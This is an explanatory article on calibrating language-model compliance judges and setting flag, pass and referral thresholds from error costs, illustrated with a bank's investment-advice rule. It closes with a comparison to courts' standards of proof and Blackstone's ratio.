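# Calibration and abstention in language-model judgments of rule compliance

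## Rules, verdicts and what it means for a judge's confidence to be right

A compliance judge is a language model that reads a rule in ordinary language and a text, such as a loan application or a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the text breaks the rule. Companies use compliance judges to moderate content, check paperwork against internal policy and test whether their own AI systems follow instructions. A judge can also report how confident it is in each verdict. A company could then leave the easy cases to the judge and send the doubtful ones to a person, provided that verdicts with 90% confidence, for example, are correct about 90% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and developers seldom report it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent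 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's input consists of the rule, the case, and instructions on how to answer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that label content under whatever policy the user supplies. In the setup shown on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message (the standing instructions that the model reads first), and a short added instruction makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

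Guard models are a narrower kind of compliance judge, trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a content policy. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt classification, where the guard model receives only the user's message, from response classification, where it also receives the answer from the generator model, which is the model being judged.

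Some judges return a graded score, such as 1 to 10, and others choose from a longer list of verdicts. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.8 received the rule, the application and a system prompt, and returned a verdict with a justification. The output had no field for confidence. In 396 checks, covering 36 rules and 11 applications, the model returned "compliant" 290 times, "policy exception" 41 times, "non-compliant" 38 times, "missing information" 25 times and "manual review required" twice.

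### Why models judge prose rules

Code can check many rules without a judge. *interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to turn one such rule, that a shop may refund cancelled orders only to the original payment source, into a small function that compares the two accounts. The model does this once, and the function then checks each refund without needing a confidence estimate.

Other rules are harder to check with code. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking assistant and could check 16 of them with code. The other four depended on meaning, such as whether the assistant had obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking, so a language model helped to judge them. Two annotators, both co-authors, labelled 208 instances of those four policies. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched them on only 39.6%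 of instances, and they upheld none of its flags on the confirmation rule. A rule can therefore be easy for people to judge but hard to check with code and too hard for a particular judge model. Mishra and colleagues went back to code for these four policies too, and acknowledge that it may miss violations that depend on meaning.

Code is least useful for rules about what an assistant may say. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls, such as commands to a booking or payment system, but it excludes policies about speech.

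Here is a rule about speech: a bank's assistant must not recommend a particular investment to a customer whose circumstances it has not asked about. It simplifies a real one. The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, and under the FCA's *COBS 9 Suitability (including basic advice)* a firm must obtain the necessary information on a client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives before it makes a personal recommendation. If it does not obtain the information, it must not make one. (Merely asking would not satisfy the FCA.)

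Suppose a customer mentions £20,000 in a savings account and asks what people do with that kind of money. Without asking any questions, the assistant replies that many savers in this position choose the bank's global share fund, which has done well for ten years. It is unclear whether this is a recommendation. The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* distinguishes advice, which requires an element of opinion, from information, which consists of facts and figures. The ten-year return is a fact, but the mention of "savers in this position" brings the reply closer to advice. Under further FCA guidance, recommendations can be explicit ("this product would be the best option for you") or implicit, so searching for the word "recommend" can't settle the question. The answer may also depend on something the customer said six messages earlier. *Between the Lines* (2026), a paper on detecting investment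 advice in chatbot conversations, treats the cumulative dialogue and the user's intent as part of the question, and calls the determination inherently subjective.

### Three sources of a confidence

Suppose the judge's verdict on the share-fund answer is "violation", with a confidence of 80%. That figure can come from three places.

One is the token probability. A language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might write next. At the step where the verdict appears, only the verdict words matter, so the usual procedure compares their logits alone. With $z_v$ for "violation" and $z_c$ for "compliant":

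$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{e^{z_v}+e^{z_c}}$$

Liu and colleagues apply this formula to guard models. It rescales, or renormalizes, the probabilities of the verdict words so that they add up to one. If the model puts 0.60 on "violation", 0.15 on "compliant" and 0.25 on the rest of its vocabulary, the judge's probability of a violation is 0.60 divided by 0.75, or 0.80. The calculation discards the remaining 0.25, even if much of it was on a word like "unclear".

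Token probabilities also have practical problems. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that many commercial models do not expose them, and that they cluster above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured format. In its tests with three Qwen3.5 models as judges, the probabilities even tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Those tests used general verification tasks, so they suggest only that the same could happen when models judge rule compliance.

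The second source is verbalized confidence, a percentage that the judge writes when the instructions ask for one. Any model can provide this, but the figure shifts with the wording of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also stress that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. A study that reports "the judge's confidence" therefore needs to say which signal it used.

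The third is sampling agreement. If the judge is run ten times with some randomness and eight runs end in "violation", the agreement is 0.8. This measures how stable the verdict is, so a judge that misunderstands implicit recommendations in the same way on every run will score 1.0 even though its verdict is wrong.

### The chance of a violation and the chance that the verdict is right

"80% confident" can mean that the answer has an 80% chance of breaking the rule, or that the verdict has an 80% chance of being correct. These two probabilities are equal when the verdict is "violation" and add up to 100% when it is "compliant". For example, if an answer has a 10% chance of breaking the rule, the verdict "compliant" has a 90% chance of being correct.

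The two readings differ more once the threshold, the probability at which a case counts as a violation, moves away from one half. If the bank sets it at 0.20, an answer with a violation probability of 0.30 gets the verdict "violation", and that verdict is probably wrong. This is intended, because the bank has chosen to flag answers even when they are more likely than not to be fine. A flag therefore doesn't mean that the judge rated a violation more likely than not.

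### Measuring calibration

Calibration is a property of many verdicts together, as it is for weather forecasts. One dry day does not refute an 80% chance of rain, but a long run of such days ought to be wet about 80% of the time. The most common measure, the expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups of similar confidence. In each group it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and it averages the gaps with the group sizes $n_m$ as weights:

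$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose the judge gives 100 verdicts on the bank's assistant, 80 with a confidence of 0.95 and 20 with a confidence of 0.65. Of the 80, 68 are correct, or 85%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Of the 20, 13 are correct, or 65%, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the verdicts gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

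The Brier score does without groups. It takes each stated probability $p_i$, subtracts the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and averages the squares:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the same 100 verdicts, with a correct verdict as the event, the score is 0.1555, and lower is better. If the bank learned to read every 0.95 as 0.85, the ECE would drop to zero while the Brier score would drop only to 0.1475. What remains is the penalty for mixing right and wrong verdicts at the same confidence. In their survey of the field, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, call the removable part calibration loss and the rest refinement loss. The Brier score is also a "proper" score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. (Brier's original version adds up the squares over all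 classes, so with two classes it comes out twice as large.)

The ECE depends on which of the two probabilities is used, and papers have used both. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) compared the predicted probability with the fraction of positive cases in each group, which for a compliance judge is the fraction of violations. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared confidence in the predicted class with accuracy, and Liu and colleagues do the same for guard models.

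Suppose the judge flags 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are real violations, and clears another 100 at 0.9 confidence, all correctly. Of the 200 verdicts, 180 are correct, so the ECE for confidence is zero. But the bank's staff, working through the flagged answers, will find 20 false flags where they expected 10. The ECE for the probability of a violation is 0.10, because the gap is 0.10 among both the flagged answers (0.9 stated, 0.8 observed) and the cleared ones (0.1 stated, none observed). Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two kinds of calibration as equivalent when there are only two classes, though they note that the ECE figures can differ. The equivalence holds only if one checks confidence separately for each verdict, which a pooled ECE does not do. The Brier score is 0.09 under either reading, because subtracting both the probability and the outcome from 1 leaves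 the squared difference unchanged.

### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

A judge may also be good at putting cases in order. Ranking ability is how well its scores place violations above compliant cases, whatever the absolute values. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant case, with ties counting half. (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it over correct and incorrect verdicts, so the same warning about two readings applies.)

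Picture ten answers from the bank's assistant, four of which break the rule, and two judges that each give a probability of violation:

| | Score on the 4 violations | Score on the 6 compliant answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Judge B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the answers it scored 0.40 are violations, but it is useless for finding them. Judge B's scores are far off as probabilities, yet a threshold of 0.95 separates violations from compliant answers without error. A even has the better Brier score, but B can be corrected. With a calibration set (cases with trusted human labels), the bank could learn to read 0.99 as "nearly always a violation" and 0.90 as "nearly never". This correction can't help A distinguish between the ten answers, because it gave them all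 the same score.

Stating the overall rate every time, as Judge A does, brings the ECE to zero on any data, which becomes a serious problem when violations are rare. The obvious remedy is to report several measures together. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) does this for language-model judges, reporting separate figures for ranking, proper scores, calibration and the risk in later decisions.

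### From scores to decisions

A few more terms describe what happens once the bank acts on the scores. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 break the rule.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 5%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real violations that the judge flags; if it catches 40 of the 50, that is 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags, so 95 false flags among the 950 compliant answers make 10%. Specificity is one minus this rate.
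- Abstention means that the judge gives no verdict and the case goes to a person or a stronger model.
- Coverage is the share of cases that the judge decides without referring them.

Raising the threshold either lowers sensitivity and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. Abstention usually needs a separate threshold. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) marks answers to questions as right or wrong, but only if an uncertainty score is at or below a set value. Otherwise it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it refers the case to a human reviewer. Voboril's loan checker has no such threshold, because the model can return "missing information" or "manual review required" as a verdict. If both count as abstentions, its coverage is 369 of 396 checks, or 93%.

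### Correct according to whom

Every measure above except coverage requires someone, possibly an expert, to know the right answer. OpenAI scores its models against "golden set" labels, and gives credit only when the model matches them under every policy in the prompt. The larger of the two safeguard models did this 46.3% of the time, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on any single rule. How the labels are produced also matters. Under the annotation guide in *FinGuard* (2026), a project on chatbots that help people break financial regulations, annotators verify a ready-made safety label for each query and response. They may well accept labels they would not have chosen on their own.

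In Voboril's trial, the existing paperwork proved an unreliable reference for judging the checker. The 11 applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, and the checker marked 11 of them. In one of the two misses, the model had recognized the exception but returned "compliant" because the application already declared it. Whether that is an error depends on how one reads the question the model was given. The checker also found genuine exceptions that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral, which a strict comparison with the paperwork would have counted as false positives. Sorting all the findings into true and false would have taken too much expert time, so Voboril reviewed only a selection. The checker tends to over-flag, but the trial yields no false positive rate, and if the model had given a confidence, there would have been no way to test it.

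Experts or annotators often differ on borderline cases, and the reference can then be either the majority's answer or the whole spread of answers. Suppose ten compliance officers read the share-fund reply and six call it a recommendation. The majority label is "violation", while a soft label records the split as 0.6. Suppose also that a judge gives a 0.6 probability of violation to each of a hundred replies that all divide the officers six to four. Its verdict of "violation" matches the majority every time, so it looks underconfident by 0.4 when scored against the majority labels, but the gap is zero when it is scored against the soft labels.

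## How the costs of error set the threshold for a finding

Suppose the bank has settled whose labels count as correct, and its judge estimates a 15% chance that a reply breaks the rule on recommendations. Whether to flag the reply depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A wrong flag holds up an acceptable answer, while a missed violation may lead a customer to put their savings into an unsuitable fund.

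### Flag or pass

Write $p$ for the probability of a violation, $C_{fp}$ for the cost of a wrong flag and $C_{fn}$ for the cost of a missed violation, and treat correct verdicts as free. A flag is wrong with probability $1-p$, so flagging costs $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$ on average, and passing costs $p\,C_{fn}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{fp}<p\,C_{fn}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

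If a wrong flag costs 1 and a missed violation costs 9, the bank should flag a case when the probability of a violation, $p$, is above a threshold of 0.1. At $p = 0.15$, flagging costs 0.85 on average and passing costs 1.35, so the bank should flag. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and it is 0.5 when they are equal. The base rate affects the decision only through $p$.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrates this standard result with a large credit card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though the payment is most likely legitimate. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, as a well-known German credit dataset does. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash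 whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. If correct verdicts have nonzero costs, each cost in the formula becomes the cost of the wrong verdict minus the cost of the right one on the same case.

### Referral as a third action

The judge can also abstain by handing the case to a person, at a cost $C_r$ that for now is the same for every case. C. K. Chow described the best rule for this situation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule, in which the judge finds the verdict with the lowest expected cost and abstains if that cost exceeds $C_r$.

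For the bank this produces two cut-offs. Passing beats referral when $p\,C_{fn}<C_r$, and flagging beats it when $(1-p)\,C_{fp}<C_r$:

$$\text{pass if } p<\frac{C_r}{C_{fn}},\qquad \text{flag if } p>1-\frac{C_r}{C_{fp}},\qquad \text{otherwise refer}$$

With a referral cost of 0.3, the judge passes replies below about 0.033, flags those above 0.7 and refers the rest.

| Probability of violation | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of referral | Cheapest action |
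|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | pass |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | refer |
| 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | refer |
| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | flag |

The judge must be 70% confident in its verdict to flag a reply, but almost 97% confident to pass one. The two thresholds are equal only when both errors cost the same, the case that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through. A bank that referred every verdict below 90% confidence to a person would pass replies with a violation probability of almost 0.1. Passing such a reply costs about 0.9 on average, three times the cost of referring it.

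Referral can also be too expensive to use at all. The most doubtful reply, in terms of cost, is the one at 0.1, where passing and flagging both cost 0.9. If a referral costs that much or more, the two cut-offs meet or cross and the judge should decide every case itself. In general, referral is never worth its cost when

$$C_r\ge\frac{C_{fp}\,C_{fn}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives the same limit. He calls it the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half that mean. If both costs are 1, the limit is 0.5.

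*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses content moderation costs that lie above this limit. It calculates the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business a company loses when customers leave. A review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, and both kinds of error cost the same. At these costs, a calibrated judge choosing between two verdicts should never refer a case, since its preferred verdict is wrong at most half the time. Yet the paper reports large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on a text moderation dataset, the cost fell from $127 when every verdict was trusted to $38 when a second, trained model chose which cases to refer.

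The explanation seems to be a mixed baseline of the kind Elkan warned about. The paper's cost formula assigns 1 to a missed error and 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 to a caught one, so catching an error appears to save 1.36 when it saves only 0.36. If the published figures follow that formula, using a single baseline gives a cost with referral of about $123 and removes most of the saving. The mixed baseline also strengthens one of the paper's negative results, because even with accounting that favours referral, choosing which cases to refer by GPT-4o-mini's raw token probability cost $138, more than never referring anything.

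### What an overconfident judge costs

Suppose 20 of the first hundred replies from the bank's assistant break the rule, and 60 of the second hundred do. A well-calibrated judge that can't tell the replies within each hundred apart gives those in the first a 0.2 probability of violation and those in the second 0.6. It refers all 200, which costs the bank 60. An overconfident judge gives them 0.02 and 0.95. It passes the first hundred, missing 20 violations at a cost of 180, and flags the second, with 40 wrong flags at a cost of 40. The total is 220, with no human review. Judges whose token probabilities cluster above 0.999, like those Qi and colleagues tested, would refer almost no replies.

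In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a general version of this result for a judge whose confidence is off by a constant amount. The effective cut-off moves by that amount, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the bank's judge overstates its confidence by ten points, it starts flagging replies at a true violation probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, and passes replies at up to 0.133 instead of 0.033.

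They also tested eight models on recorded human decisions, inferring each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to refer. The model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loan approvals to 27 points too high on predicting whether crowd workers had called a Wikipedia comment toxic. The Wikipedia task is the closest of the set to rule compliance, and overestimating accuracy there means too few referrals.

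Not every calibration error costs something. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the exact loss when the only actions are to flag or pass. Let $t$ be the cost-based threshold and $c(p)$ the actual share of violations among cases with score $p$. The loss per case is

$$(C_{fp}+C_{fn})\,\lvert c(p)-t\rvert$$

if the score and the true share fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. For the replies scored 0.02, that is 10 × |0.2 − 0.1| = 1, the difference between passing at 1.8 and flagging at 0.8. A judge that gives 0.4 to replies that break the rule 90% of the time loses nothing here, because the bank flags them either way. A large ECE can therefore be harmless and a small one expensive, depending on whether the errors lie near a cut-off.

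### When ranking is enough

In the earlier example of ten answers, Judge B ranked the answers perfectly but scored even the six compliant ones 0.90. With the cut-offs computed from costs, it flags all ten, and the six wrong flags cost 6. Judge A, which is calibrated and scored every answer 0.40, refers all ten at a cost of 3. If the bank instead took its threshold from labelled cases, Judge B's scoring errors would cost nothing.

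If the bank computes its threshold from the costs of error, the judge's scores have to be calibrated probabilities, at least near the cut-offs. If the bank has a calibration set, it can instead try each possible threshold on that set and keep the one with the lowest total cost of errors. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, an older kind of statistical model whose scores are too extreme but usually in the right order. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that choosing the right threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration, provided that the true share of violations never falls as the score rises.

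Referral needs two cut-offs. Pietraszek shows how to find both from a ranking using the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate reject thresholds for each class did better on remote-sensing images.

Choosing the threshold from data requires the same labelled cases as recalibration, and the resulting threshold fits only one set of costs. If the bank decides that a missed violation costs 20 instead of 9, it has to search the labelled cases again, whereas with calibrated probabilities it can just recompute the threshold from the formula. When costs differ from reply to reply, the bank needs a threshold for every cost ratio, which amounts to estimating the whole calibration curve.

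Both methods also depend on the base rate in the labelled cases. Elkan gives a correction for calibrated probabilities, which is valid if the labelled cases and the real ones differ only in how common violations are. Suppose half the cases in the bank's calibration set are violations, but only 5% of real replies break the rule. A probability of 0.70 on the calibration set then corresponds to about 0.11 for real replies.

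Neither method helps when replies with the same score differ in how likely they are to break the rule. Suppose that replies scored 0.08 do break the rule 8% of the time, but that a quarter of them went to first-time investors and break it 26% of the time, while the rest break it 2% of the time. Without referral, the bank passes them all. It should flag the replies to first-time investors, but no threshold on this score can separate those replies from the rest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss, and reducing it takes more information about the case or a better judge.

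### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

A change in the costs of error should move the threshold for a finding but not the estimated probability. A judge that is told the costs and left to decide may change both. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that reviewed software patches and estimated the chance that each patch would fail its tests. The prompts differed only in the cost of approving a bad patch, which was either equal to the cost of rejecting a good one or ten times as high, and in the matching threshold.

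The estimates for the same patch moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no common direction. Part of this was ordinary variation between runs, but three of the four models' estimates clearly moved more than that. Mistral-medium-3.5 gave the printed threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a second model had given the patch a clean result. With the tenfold cost in the prompt, all four models made decisions with higher losses than rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the high-cost threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the losses fell for every model, to between 1.00 and 1.13 per pair of patches. Rejecting every patch gives a loss of exactly 1, so even this method gave no useful policy for approving patches at that cost ratio.

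Models may also ignore the costs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models a point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 for an error. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. Abstaining on their behalf whenever their stated confidence fell below the optimal threshold improved every model's average score on the hardest set of questions. By contrast, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that when GPT-5-mini was told the costs and had more room to reason, its share of cost-optimal choices between acting and referring rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. However, their prompts supplied an accuracy figure for each case, while Wang's models had to estimate their own accuracy.

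These effects come from code review and exam questions, so their size may not carry over to rule compliance. There is still a fairly strong case for applying the costs of error in code, since doing so takes one line and lets the bank check the probabilities separately from the decision.

### Fallible reviewers and disputed costs

Chow's rule with a fixed referral cost assumes that the reviewer always gets the case right. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of compliant replies. A referral then costs 0.3 + 0.1 × 9p + 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.8p, and the referral band shrinks from 0.033–0.7 to about 0.049–0.33. Reviewers probably make more errors than this on the cases that a judge finds doubtful. Ten compliance officers split six to four on the share-fund reply, so an officer picked at random has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the majority.

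Review capacity is limited too. Pietraszek points out that if cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the share the judge can refer is capped at the ratio of the review rate to the arrival rate. Franc and colleagues prove that such a cap leads to the same kind of rule as a fixed referral cost, and so does a limit on the average cost of errors among accepted verdicts. Guaranteeing that limit from a finite sample is a separate statistical problem. Under a cap, the bank in effect raises the referral cost until the queue is short enough. At a referral cost of 0.6, for example, the band narrows to 0.067–0.4. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that when the two error costs are equal, the cases to refer first are those nearest one half. With costs of 1 and 9, reviewers should start with the replies at 0.1.

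The costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, while refusing a legitimate one costs about $20 in annoyance, whatever its size. If the harm from a bad recommendation is proportional to the savings at stake, a miss that costs 9 for a customer with £20,000 costs 0.9 for one with £2,000 and 90 for one with £200,000. The judge could then pass a reply to the customer with £2,000 if the probability of a violation is below 0.33, but a reply to the customer with £200,000 only if it is below 0.0033.

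People will also dispute the figures, partly because errors harm different people. Bachar and colleagues priced an error by the company's lost business, which leaves out harm to viewers who stay. A bank that counted only its own losses might put a missed violation at 3 where a customer would say 9, which raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 when referral isn't an option. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids naming costs by setting limits on referral rates, but choosing those limits still means trading one kind of error against the other. Courts make a similar choice when they set a standard of proof.

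Decision theory can't settle that dispute or establish that a judge's probabilities are accurate enough to use. With a lower cut-off of 0.033, the bank is relying on the judge to distinguish a 2% chance of a violation from a 5% chance, and the bank can check this only with labelled cases.

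## What courts' standards of proof show about probability thresholds

Courts also have to act on uncertain findings. A standard of proof serves as their threshold, setting how convinced a judge or jury must be before finding against someone. American courts use three main standards. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is stricter, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the strictest.

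### The reasons courts gave

*In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. A New York judge found against him on a preponderance of the evidence, as state law allowed, and acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults, because the accused can lose their liberty and good name.

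Justice Harlan agreed with the result and wrote separately about the harm done by mistaken verdicts. A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes be wrong. A higher standard of proof means fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals. In a lawsuit over money, wrongly favouring one side is generally no worse than wrongly favouring the other, so "more likely than not" is a sensible standard. In a criminal trial, Harlan wrote, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

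The Supreme Court required the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), where a mother had asked the state to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. A preponderance standard would have made the son share the risk of error equally with the state, although he had more to lose. But the Court declined to apply the criminal standard, reasoning that doctors and family would keep observing the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment, and that releasing someone who needs treatment harms that person too. It also questioned whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is mentally ill and dangerous, because that depends on how experts interpret the facts.

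### The numbers judges and jurors give

Courts seldom attach numbers to these standards, and some discourage trial judges from even defining reasonable doubt for jurors (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020), so researchers have asked judges and jurors for figures. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared a postal survey of judges with answers from 69 people on jury duty in Illinois. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal court in New York published the answers of ten judges from its own district. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, wrote to every federal judge, and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, mostly from state trial courts. The figures below are averages, except those for the ten New York judges, which are ranges.

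| Survey | Respondents | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | about 350 judges | 61% | not reported | 89% |
| Simon and Mahan | 69 jurors | 77% | not reported | 79% |
| *Fatico* | 10 judges | just over 50% | 60–75% | 76–95% |
| McCauliff | up to 175 judges | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 124 judges | 54% | 73% | 90% |

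Judges' average figures for reasonable doubt have changed very little over four decades, but individual judges differ widely. Of the 347 judges who gave Simon and Mahan a figure, 106 required complete certainty, while 108 would convict at 80% or less. One of the New York judges put the standard at 76% and another at 95%. If those figures reflect how each judge weighs the two kinds of error, the first considers a wrongful conviction about 3 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the second 19 times as bad.

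Jurors hardly distinguished between the civil and criminal standards. Eleven of the 69 would convict at a probability of 50% or less. People's stated thresholds may also differ from the ones they apply. Simon and Mahan's jurors heard a recording of a murder trial, and 32 of them estimated the probability of guilt before voting. Those who then voted to convict had given an average estimate of only 68%.

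These differences matter more when more cases fall between the competing thresholds. The court in *Fatico* guessed that the choice between 80% and 99% would affect no more than one criminal case in ten, because guilt is usually either clear or very doubtful. The bank can count such cases from its language-model judge's scores, but the count would be too low if the judge were overconfident.

Verbal standards are also hard to adjust. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton in which changing the legal definition of the standard had no effect on mock jurors' verdicts. When the instructions gave a number (51%, 71% or 91%), higher numbers led to more acquittals. Wording can also change how likely guilt seems. Colorado's new jury instruction describes reasonable doubt as a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. In *The effect of jury instructions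 on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, a mock-jury study with 896 participants, adding that phrase made people more confident of guilt. Kudum and colleagues' code-reviewing models reacted similarly when the prompt changed the costs of error. If the bank tells its language-model judge to flag only "clear" violations, it won't know what threshold it has set, and it may also have changed the judge's probabilities.

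Confidence expressed as a number still needs to be calibrated. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recounts a 2004 case in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile that rested on one eyewitness. The witness had rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten, and the court cited Simon and Mahan's survey to show that few judges would convict at 80%. But her rating is a verbalized confidence, and such ratings may be badly calibrated.

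### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction costs ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the cost formula gives a threshold for conviction of

$$\frac{10}{10+1}\approx 0.91$$

If eleven defendants each have a 10/11 probability of guilt, then on average ten are guilty and one is innocent. Acquitting them all frees ten guilty people, and convicting them all punishes one innocent person. Someone who regards those outcomes as equally bad should be indifferent between acquitting and convicting at 10/11, and should convict only when the probability of guilt is higher.

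Blackstone's ten to one is only one of the ratios that writers have proposed. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* reports historical ratios from 1 to 1,000, including Benjamin Franklin's 100. If a ratio is taken as how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, these give thresholds from 0.5 to 0.999, and Franklin's gives 0.99. According to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026), writers have used Blackstone's remark to justify a criminal standard between 90% and 99%.

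*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) points out that a conviction threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted, not just ten to one. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty.

Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people, using perfectly calibrated probabilities of guilt and convicting above a threshold of 0.91. In the first court, 900 defendants have a 0.95 probability of guilt and 100 have a 0.10 probability. The court convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 10 are guilty. It makes 4.5 wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal. In the second court, 500 defendants have a 0.99 probability of guilt and 500 have a 0.80 probability. The court convicts 5 innocent people and acquits 400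 guilty ones, or 80 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

Both courts are minimizing the harm from error, given what they know. The bank should therefore not expect nine wrong flags for every missed violation just because it treats a missed violation as nine times as bad as a wrong flag. Observing that ratio would not show that its threshold was right, either.

### Deterrence and base rates

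The relative harm of wrongful liability and wrongful acquittal may be too narrow a basis for a standard of proof. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that courts should set standards by their effect on how people behave. A low standard deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear being wrongly found liable. High stakes alone do not justify a high standard, since they can increase the harm from both kinds of error in the same proportion. A doctor choosing a treatment would weigh its benefits to the sick against its harm to the healthy. Kaplow notes that nobody would choose one by the maxim that ten sick patients should go untreated before one healthy patient has needless surgery.

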